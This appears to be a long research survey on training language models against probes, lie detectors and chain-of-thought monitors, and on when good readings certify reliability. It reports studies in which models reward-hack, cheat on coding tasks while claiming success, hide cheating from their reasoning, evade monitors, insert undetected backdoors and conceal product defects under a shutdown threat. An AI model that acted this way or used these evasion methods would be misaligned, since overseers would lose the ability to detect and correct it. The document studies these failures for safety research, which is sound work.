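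After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read activations from the frozen copy or from the trained model. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test that claim, because changing the representations couldn't raise the reward. It does show that the activations didn't drift enough in this run to spoil the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with more optimisation the model might learn to evade the probes.

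### A probe with an exact checker

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, used one probe in several roles. A model with half a billion parameters solved Countdown puzzles, which require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. On a model already trained with that checker, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 which attempts would succeed.

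Picking the best of 16 finished answers by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the probe score became the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. No gradient ran through the probe, so the first term still allows this failure.

In a second run, from an earlier version of the model, the probe rewarded phrases typical of careful step-by-step reasoning, and all the responses adopted them. These phrases had a correlation of 0.32 with correct answers in the model trained with the checker, but 0.03 after training on the probe. One response used all four of its numbers properly but reached 84 instead of the target of 25.

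Two other designs kept the checker in training. One multiplied the checker's reward by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other used the probe to choose which four of eight attempts the model would learn from. The model's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time with the first design and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% when training on the checker alone, and neither gain was statistically clear. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less it directly influences training. However, the two designs that avoided collapse also kept an exact reward for correct answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of limiting the probe from that of keeping the checker.

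## Readable reasoning as a sign of honest work

Anyone who has the text can read a chain of thought, whereas a probe needs access to the model's activations. The text can be evidence of how the model reached its answer because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and builds on them. Developers also usually try to keep this text out of the reward, so training puts little pressure on the model to make it look good.

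*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a model given an impossible coding task. In one response, the model considered tampering with the program's clock and noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably cheating". In another, it cheated without any hint of this in its reasoning and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

A reader who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning can conclude that the work was honest only by assuming that the text reflects the process behind the answer, a property called *faithfulness*. If a model copies an answer from a leaked key and then writes a plausible derivation, its reasoning looks innocent but isn't faithful. Faithful reasoning can also reveal dishonest work, such as when a model openly states its plan to cheat.

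Guan and colleagues argue that oversight doesn't need fully faithful reasoning. They measure monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour. This depends on the monitor as well as the model, since faithful reasoning in French is no use to a monitor that can't read it. Their score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

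Calculating the score requires knowing what the model really did. Some tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can find the reason for the resulting change in behaviour. Others use mathematics problems that require one of a few known theorems, or coding tasks whose tests the model can pass only by tampering with them.

### Thoughts that never reach the page

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then trained a model on whether its final answers were correct, hoping that heavier use of written reasoning would also make that reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28%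 on one benchmark and 20% on another. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in the reward on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also leave important things out of their written reasoning. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. The tools can misread activations, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a developer who searched the reasoning for signs of this suspicion would have missed many cases.

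### Reasoning exposed to the reward

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising suspicious reasoning can clean up the text while the misconduct continues. Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward has proved difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three incidents from Anthropic's own documents:

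| Claude models | Extent of exposure | Apparent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training | Technical error |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | Another technical error |

The 8% error went unnoticed for a long time. A reader of the post quotes Anthropic's explanation that it affected only three areas of training: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and math environments.

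Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but concedes that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The company also screens training environments in advance for flaws that a model could exploit, but acknowledges that this screening didn't catch every problem in time.

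Redwood Research proposes a test of whether exposed reasoning influenced the reward. The developer takes a sample of finished episodes, changes the reasoning but not the actions or the answer, and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than it does when the same episode is graded twice, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Random edits could miss a grader that reacts only to rare content, so some of the altered texts should probably contain an admission of misconduct.

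Reading what the grader receives would also have caught the larger fault. If 8% of episodes are exposed, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. At 0.01%, the chance is only 1%, and a developer would need to sample about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one. Redwood suggests paying extra attention to influential parts of training such as the end, where the smaller fault occurred.

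Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These figures are rough, since Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. Its broader criticism, which doesn't depend on them, is that a developer that cannot keep a signal out of training when it means to may also be wrong about which of its other safety measurements are held out.

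Redwood grants that Anthropic relied little on monitorable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority. Anthropic judged the model's alignment from other evidence, including an alignment audit, internal use of the model, monitoring of training data and tests of how well the model could act covertly. The incidents therefore damaged that assessment less than they would have damaged one that rested on clean reasoning.

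### Similar cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI found the same kind of fault in several released models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, the complete records of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's score.

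After reviewing this evidence, Redwood Research considered about 80% of its initial concern resolved. It was still concerned about a possible small effect on something rare. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives 150, an arithmetic error). The average reward would hardly change, and results on the standard monitorability tests might not change at all, but over a very large training run the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood estimated the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

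Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a clearer sign of harm in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During the run, which put training pressure on the reasoning, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

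If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so a developer who counted only those would have seen a 10% drop. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, hack-related statements stayed roughly constant, so the exposure is a likely cause of the decline in mentions. However, these were small runs, and the pressure on the reasoning may have been stronger than in the accidental cases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

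### Other reasons for less open reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training is largely responsible. But he doubts the accidental exposures are the main cause. Claude models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their output and sometimes think in the output, so a reward for better output can also change how they reason. The examples used to start reasoning training may also include cases where a model clearly thought about something without writing it down. On this view, training has mostly made the models less likely to write down thoughts they don't need to write, without making them much better at thinking without text.

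A KL penalty can help keep a model honest when a lie detector labels its data, but it may make the model's reasoning less honest. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models in a coding environment with known vulnerabilities and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. Their reasoning matched the cheating only when they were trained without a KL penalty. This may be because the penalty discourages unusual text, such as a plan to cheat, while the reward reinforces the cheating itself. The difference comes from two runs, so it may not generalize.

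OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several stages of development affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning. A model that can carry out a harmful plan without writing it down need not leave the evidence that a model reliant on written reasoning would. The second is *controllability*, the model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding certain words.

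In the November 2026 study, models got better at working without written reasoning when pretraining made them better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence linking better pretraining to unwritten reasoning.

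This is less reassuring than OpenAI's earlier findings. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. One open model's compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect of such training varies. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the frontier models of the time.

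Controllability can also go unnoticed if nobody measures it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on controllability than all current models, but it came out before the benchmark existed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

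### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If penalising suspicious reasoning teaches a model to hide it, a developer could instead reward reasoning that gives a lot of information about what the model goes on to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this without a monitor and without labels for good or bad behaviour. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for a pair is

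$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning texts for the same prompt. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the *conditional mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

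Suppose there are four samples and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three samples, the average is 35% and the reward is $\log(0.80/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If it has a probability of 80% after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is 0, because a reader who saw only the prompt could have predicted the output just as well.

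Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how far the probability of an output, given the reasoning, may move from its value under the original model. Without this limit, a model could develop a private code, such as writing "moreover" before it cheats and "also" before it does honest work. The reasoning would then predict the output very well, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. The limit discourages such a code because those words don't predict cheating in the original model.

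The model can increase its reward either by revealing what it was already going to do or by switching to behaviour that its reasoning describes more openly, and the formula doesn't favour one over the other.

### Three models with degraded reasoning

One test used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to reason more briefly. Another language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the training for brevity had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. Training on the new reward recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss in rating. A simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive in this test, so the result is weak evidence for the more elaborate objective.

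Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the visible tests on coding problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs were actually correct.

| Training after the model had learned to evade | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms on other programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
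| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| New reward with limit on outputs | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| New reward without limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, undetected hacks fell from about 85 to 17 in every 100 programs. Most of this drop came from the model more often writing the kind of reasoning that had already led to correct code before this training. The monitor also caught more of the remaining hacks. Length explains little of the gain, since the reward for length produced reasoning about as long without a similar drop in undetected hacks. Without the limit on outputs, both hacks and correct programs became rarer, and about three quarters of the monitor's alarms were false.

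In a third test, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. The documents also described a monitor and a threat of shutdown if it detected the concealment. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant responses, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After training on the new reward, the denial rate fell to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials. The denial rate was still far above the original model's 0.7%. The limit on outputs seems to have kept it from falling further, because without the limit the denials disappeared entirely.

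The objective also helped with reasoning that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The reasoning became shorter, so extra length can't explain this gain either.

### Can reasoning earn the reward without causing the answer?

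The reward depends on how the probability of the same output changes when the model works from a different reasoning text. Text that has no influence on the output therefore gets no reward, which is an advantage over a penalty that depends only on how the text looks. But the influence need not come from the stated reasons. Suppose a model settles on option B within its first few words, writes a respectable argument and ends with "so the answer is B". That last sentence is enough to make B much more likely than it would be after reasoning that ends with C, even if the argument before it has no effect on the output. The limit on outputs doesn't prevent this, because the original model already responds to the last sentence in the same way.

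Anwar and colleagues checked for this by removing copied answers from the reasoning, and monitorability hardly changed. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and measured how the probabilities of the outcomes changed. After training, the reasoning had more influence on the output in the coding and customer-support tests, but not on the safety benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the monitor seems to have benefited because the model less often wrote that it would comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply in its answer. This makes the reasoning a more accurate guide to what the model will do, but doesn't show that the reasoning determined the answer.

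Another measure was the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On the science questions, this share was 41.9% for the original GPT-OSS-120B and rose to at most 45.5% after training, with widely overlapping 95% intervals. More than half of the texts therefore had no single passage with a clear effect of that size, although the effects of many small steps could add up to a large one.

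Ordinary training on correct answers can also make reasoning easier to monitor without making the answer depend more on that reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that higher monitorability after such training often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention weights are a poor guide to what a network uses, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning became less important, but it is a reason not to treat higher monitorability as proof of faithfulness.

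The formula also gives a model little reward for disclosing misconduct it commits every time. If the model cheats in the same way on every attempt at a prompt, the prompt alone predicts the output, and an admission in the reasoning adds almost no information. Anwar and colleagues' models still varied in their behavior between attempts, so an admission could add information. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

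## What decided whether the property followed the signal

In all six cases, training moved the signal in the intended direction. The property improved in some runs but stayed the same or got worse in others. The table below summarises one main experiment per case. For readable reasoning, it covers the coding experiment that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) ran at OpenAI, in which a second language model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating and its verdict affected the reward.

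| Signal | How it entered training | Effect on the signal | Effect on the property | What showed the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low calibration error | Squared-error term in a reward that also paid for correct answers | Error fell sharply | Accuracy held steady, and confidence became a somewhat better guide to which answers were right | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| Citations, legal terms and length | Reward for the counts | All three rose | Correct answers almost disappeared | Share of responses containing an answer |
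| Agreement between answers | Reward for matching the majority | Rose throughout | Accuracy rose, then fell | Answer key |
| Silent lie detector | Labels for preference data | Few responses set off the alarm | Mostly honest with a sensitive detector, almost always lying with a weak one | Separate judge of which responses were lies |
| Low harmfulness score from a probe | Term in the loss, with gradients through the probe | Penalty fell to zero with a frozen probe | Still harmful with a frozen probe, much less so with a refitted one, though often off-topic or incoherent | Ratings of the answers |
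| Reasoning without signs of cheating | Monitor's verdict in the reward | Monitor stopped raising alarms | Somewhat less cheating, but the rest went undetected | Task in which cheating was easy to verify |

### Which factors mattered most

Seven factors might explain these outcomes. In rough order of importance, they are how hard it is to gain the property compared with imitating its signature, whether training has contact with ground truth, what the detector misses, whether the detector is refitted, how broad the search is, the KL penalty, and whether gradients reach the detector. This order is a judgement, since few experiments changed only one factor at a time.

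**Relative difficulty.** Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the score. This explanation fits every case, but only because whichever route training took can be called the easier one afterwards. It is more useful when the difficulty of each route can be compared beforehand, and one clue is whether another part of the objective rewards the behaviour that the signal is meant to rule out. In the attention experiment, the task loss rewarded using the forbidden words. In Cundy and Gleave's labels, a lie that the detector missed usually scored higher than the truth. In OpenAI's coding tasks, cheating was an easy way to pass the tests. All three produced evasion in at least some runs.

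By contrast, the loss that Libon and colleagues used did not reward harmful answers, and Prasad and colleagues' reward did not favor false claims. The two toxicity experiments by Wehner and Fritz also fit this pattern. Preference training on probe labels reduced toxicity, while a probe penalty made little difference when the model was also learning to imitate toxic comments. The experiments used different training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

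Kaufmann and colleagues tested the idea more directly, in work that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. Before training, they classified each reward on the chain of thought as aligned with the reward on the output, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. As they had predicted, conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. These rewards were also difficult to optimise.

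The same survey describes an Anthropic experiment that made imitation harder. Researchers trained a model to insert backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model argued that the backdoor was harmless. When the model had to get past both monitors, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed undetected. The commenter Josh Levy points out that the monitor in OpenAI's experiment read the reasoning but not the actions, so the model only had to hide its intent in one place. OpenAI deliberately withheld the actions to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

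Even when the signal and the property don't conflict, the property may not follow the signal. Neither the majority-vote reward nor the legal-vocabulary reward specifically favored wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed under both. It also fell when the Countdown probe was the only reward. Agreement, word counts and careful-sounding phrases were easier to produce than correct answers.

The clearest evidence that ground truth mattered comes from the small programming experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, though only from single runs. Refitting the weak reward model on real test results preserved much more quality than leaving it frozen. In the Countdown experiment, the two designs that kept an exact checker also avoided the collapse, but they changed how the probe was used in training too.

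A reward tied to the truth still has to favour the property the developer wants. A Brier reward uses the answer key, but without a separate reward for correctness it led a model to answer everything wrongly with zero confidence. A database of real statutes didn't stop a legal model from repeating the same citations. Rewards also don't always need to be checked against the truth during training. Prasad and colleagues fitted their reward probes to labels from a search-backed grader before reinforcement learning, and the probes remained useful throughout a 360-step run. The method that rewarded informative reasoning used no labels for good or bad behaviour, yet it reduced undetected cheating.

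Cundy and Gleave varied the share of lies the detector caught and found that honesty changed sharply with it. The larger replication found a more gradual change. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant kinds of data. When majority voting supplies the training signal, questions where the majority is wrong act like missed lies, because training rewards the errors.

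A detector's accuracy before training does not reliably predict what happens when a model trains on it. The Countdown probe was highly accurate beforehand but failed as the only reward. Libon and colleagues found that a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes separated harmful from benign text about equally well at the start, but the set of 16 was the better training signal. In the legal case, the program may have counted words perfectly, but the counts were weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. Calibration error can miss a model that gives every answer the same confidence.

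In Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the model evaded detection without refitting but changed its behaviour substantially with it. Results from the image-classifier and programming experiments also supported refitting. However, majority voting recomputes its target from the changing model at every step, so the target can become wrong as the model does. Researchers also refitted the successful probes as the model changed, but they used examples with fixed labels. Refitting therefore seems to help only when the labels come from outside the model. It doesn't apply to a simple word count, and none of the main calibration or reasoning experiments tested it.

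**Search.** A wider search helps a model find whatever the reward favours, whether that is the property or a way around the detector. The evidence that it leads to evasion comes mainly from Cundy and Gleave's comparison of GRPO with DPO, which didn't isolate the effect of search. In other cases the problem was too narrow a search, as with the models that almost never stated low confidence. In majority voting, a bonus for rare answers preserved correct minority answers.

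A **KL penalty** preserves what the reference model already does, so its effect depends on the reference. Cundy and Gleave found that a stronger penalty kept the model honest when the reference was mostly honest and the detector missed about a third of lies. With a very low penalty, the model used the same evasive template for every response. The replication tested a narrower range of penalties and found little effect. In UK AISI's experiment, the penalty seemed to make a cheating model's reasoning less honest. Libon and colleagues started from harmful models and applied the penalty only to ordinary instructions, so it didn't directly preserve the harmful answers.

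**Gradients.** No experiment changed only whether gradients reached the instrument. Such gradients explain how a probe's reading can break, but rewards without them also failed in the legal, majority-vote, Countdown and reasoning cases. Fel and colleagues got better results by reading a frozen copy of the model, but they also switched to reinforcement learning. The design of the probe may matter too. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner's finding that models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes based on attention or on the highest score in a text held up better.

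### The dispute over interpretability signals

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method, because they need those techniques to notice misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2022 that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect.

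OpenAI's coding experiment supports the warning, but it doesn't show that such training always fails. Early on, adding the monitor to the reward made the model more capable without increasing cheating. The model learned to fool the monitor only with further training. Mowshowitz suggests this happened because fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than not cheating. A developer could in principle stop training before this happens, but would need some other measure of cheating to know when.

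The rule is also hard to follow strictly. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as pressure on the monitor. The OpenAI researchers raise a milder version of this concern. Fixing only the flaws in the training environment that the monitor reveals may push the model towards hacks the monitor can't detect, though they had found no evidence of this. Taken literally, the rule would leave developers few options after an alarm. One is to discard the model and start again, as in MacDermott's thought experiment.

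Developers who train only on outputs may still damage their ability to monitor a model's reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures improved the trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a softer norm of avoiding training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

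The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that research on training with model internals is reasonable because all alignment training uses proxies, and whether a particular one breaks is an empirical question. A probe that can be fooled can still work if the intended behaviour is easy to learn and fooling the probe is harder. The hallucination results and the results with refitted harmfulness probes are consistent with this. In the attention experiment, by contrast, the workaround was very easy for the network to learn.

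*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a reply in which Bronson Schoen argues that the main issue is whether a held-out detector remains. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for problems in the reasoning, and then in the activations. After training on the activations, there may be nowhere left to look. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read activations and that they needn't all fail together. The image classifier gives this some support, since a non-linear probe succeeded there after a linear one had failed, but it doesn't show which instruments would still work in a language model with an incentive to hide something.

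Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it hides misbehaviour. The savings could be tempting. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing probe rewards for 300 training steps, and estimated that a search-backed grader would have cost about $344,000. Beyond rewarding probe scores, their company, Goodfire, wants to predict what a model will learn from a piece of training data and intervene to change what it learns. The hallucination study tests only a small part of this plan.

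Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he defends a brain-inspired design that updates beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a faraway friend is suffering can feel bad, but he argues that this feeling changes what a person wants rather than directly changing the belief. An interpretability tool could likewise read a system's beliefs and supply a reward that updates only its desires, so the reward would create no direct pressure to make the beliefs unreadable.

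Byrnes concedes in a later footnote that if the system happens to try a deception that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Fel and colleagues' results with a frozen copy fit the argument, because the readings stayed fixed, and also the concession, because long runs still produced moralising and repeated refusals. A frozen copy only partly matches Byrnes's design, because the trained model's beliefs can still change. No known set of parameters in current language models holds desires but not beliefs.

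Others argue that the danger depends on how superficial the measured feature is. A model can easily change a superficial marker, but hiding a concept it relies on might damage its thinking. The legal word counts fit this view. The persistence of harmfulness in the activations may fit it too, since a model needs the concept to understand many requests. The strongest reply comes from Byrnes, who argues in a discussion below the post that a model can keep an accurate internal representation that the instrument no longer detects. This happened with the pronouns in the attention experiment. None of the six cases varied how much the model needed the measured feature, so the proposed link remains an inference.

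### Does refitting leave an independent instrument?

Nanda expected refitted probes to work better as training signals but worried that repeated refitting would make a model's representations harder to read. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. Libon and colleagues' results support the expectation that refitted probes work better. They also found little damage to readability after at most 50 updates. A new linear probe on Mistral did about as well when they refitted the 16 training probes from scratch after every update as when they kept them frozen. However, refitting from scratch did make harmfulness harder to read in some later layers.

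These figures don't fully resolve the worry about independence, because a new linear probe fitted to the same labelled examples is much like the one the next refitting would have produced. Its accuracy shows that a linear probe can still read the signal, but it could miss the same things the training probe missed. Tests on other data are more informative. On three further collections of harmful and harmless text, new probes had an AUROC of at least 0.91 in the models trained with continuously refitted probes, though one result had fallen from 0.97 to 0.91.

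*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes running evaluations on an earlier version of the model that was not trained on interpretability signals. This makes the measurements more trustworthy, but they describe the old model, and later training may have changed the new one in ways that matter. The post also compares repeated training to natural selection. Each round removes the misbehaviour that the tools detect, further capabilities training produces more, and the kinds that the tools miss accumulate over many rounds. Libon and colleagues' runs were too short to test this, and their loss did not reward harmful behaviour. None of the six cases combines refitted probes with long training and a strong incentive to evade detection.

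## When a good reading should not count as a certificate

After training, a developer may have many good readings and must decide whether any of them is sufficient evidence that the model is reliable. A reading supports that claim only to the extent that reliable models produce it more often than unreliable ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{reading})}=\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})}\times\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{unreliable})}.$$

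A good reading can serve as a certificate only if the last ratio is large and someone knows that it is. Several common circumstances rule this out. A reading that fails on these grounds can still be a reason to examine a model more closely, but it shouldn't settle the question.

### Signals that shaped the model

A signal used in training should not count as a certificate, even though training on a signal has sometimes produced the property. Success and failure can give the same reading, as two of the runs in the 1,000-answer example did. The developer then needs other evidence to tell them apart, and that evidence is the real certificate. A direct measurement of the property can still count after training. If a model trains on correct answers and then gets 90% of new questions right, 90% is still a fair estimate of its accuracy on questions of that kind.

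A diagnostic that was never used in training can also lose its value if it is computed from the same inputs as a signal that was. Sahoo and Shenk's Confidence Theater Score was never part of the legal model's reward, but it was computed from the same three counts, so it rose while accuracy collapsed.

Choosing among checkpoints usually does less damage, and the effect of luck is easy to calculate. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, compared with 1.5 for 10 checkpoints and 3.2 for 1,000. If every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so the winner will score about 83%. Checkpoints from one training run share many of their mistakes,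 which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the inflation for 100 checkpoints falls to 1.1 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points.

Repeated attempts make a pass-or-fail test less reliable. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing and a lab tries 100 bad models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes score inflation caused by luck, but not systematic error. If the checkpoint scored best because the detector misses the kind of lies it tells, the detector will miss them on the new questions too.

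### Signatures that are cheap to produce

Some good readings are weak evidence of reliability even if nobody has trained on them. A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, and one that always picks option A gets a perfect self-consistency score. A developer can check for this weakness by trying to build an unreliable model that gives the desired reading, and if that is easy, the reading can't serve as a certificate.

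Mathematical proofs can have the same weakness. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested EEGNet, a small neural network that predicts which of four movements a person is imagining from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. Bindra trained a separate network for each of nine people and tested it on a later recording session. Average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

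The certificate limited how far the network's outputs could move. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if changing its input by a distance $\epsilon$ never changes its output by more than $L\epsilon$. Bindra obtained a value for $L$ by multiplying bounds for the individual layers, then disturbed the inputs and found that the outputs stayed within the limit for all nine people and every size of disturbance tested. Bindra also used gradients to search for the most damaging disturbance of a given size. At $\epsilon=0.25$, this attack lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%. At $\epsilon=0.5$, accuracy fell to about 17%, worse than guessing.

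These results are consistent. Suppose the network gives "left hand" a score of 2.0 and "right hand" 1.6, and $L$ is 20. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the certificate allows the outputs to move by up to 5, but a shift of less than half a point is enough to change the decision. The certificate limited only how far the scores could move. Treating it as proof that the decisions were safe meant assuming that the correct option had a lead too large for that movement to erase. Bindra tested that assumption by counting a correct decision as certified safe only if its lead exceeded about $\sqrt2L\epsilon$, and found that no decisions qualified at any $\epsilon$ above zero.

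The stricter check failed, but the original check could not have failed if Bindra calculated $L$ correctly, because the limit is a theorem. It holds for a useless network as well as for a good one, so the ratio in the formula above is exactly 1.

Bindra describes the result as a Goodhart failure, but the networks don't seem to have been trained on the certificate. The result is better evidence that a certificate can be too easy to pass. Bindra also concludes that the gap doesn't depend on the type of model, because two older decoding methods lost 33 and 24 points under the same attack. But those methods had no certificate, so their losses show only that they were vulnerable to the attack too.

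Another kind of certificate concerns generalisation, how well a model performs on data it hasn't seen. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify this directly, because it depends on unknown data. Test accuracy is an imperfect substitute because it can miss, for example, a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.

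They propose a different proxy, which measures how sharply the training loss changes during a series of small, partly random changes to the model's parameters. In their experiments, it flagged overfitted and backdoored models that test accuracy did not reveal. A company can add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the proxy correctly but keeps its training data private. For one image-recognition network, producing the proof took about 89 minutes, while proving every step of training would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours.

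The proof shows that the calculation is correct, but not that the company used authentic training data or that low sharpness goes with good performance in this model. Developers already use training methods that reduce sharpness directly. These methods often improve generalisation too, but a verifier would still have to check that this relationship holds for models trained this way.

### No ground truth after training

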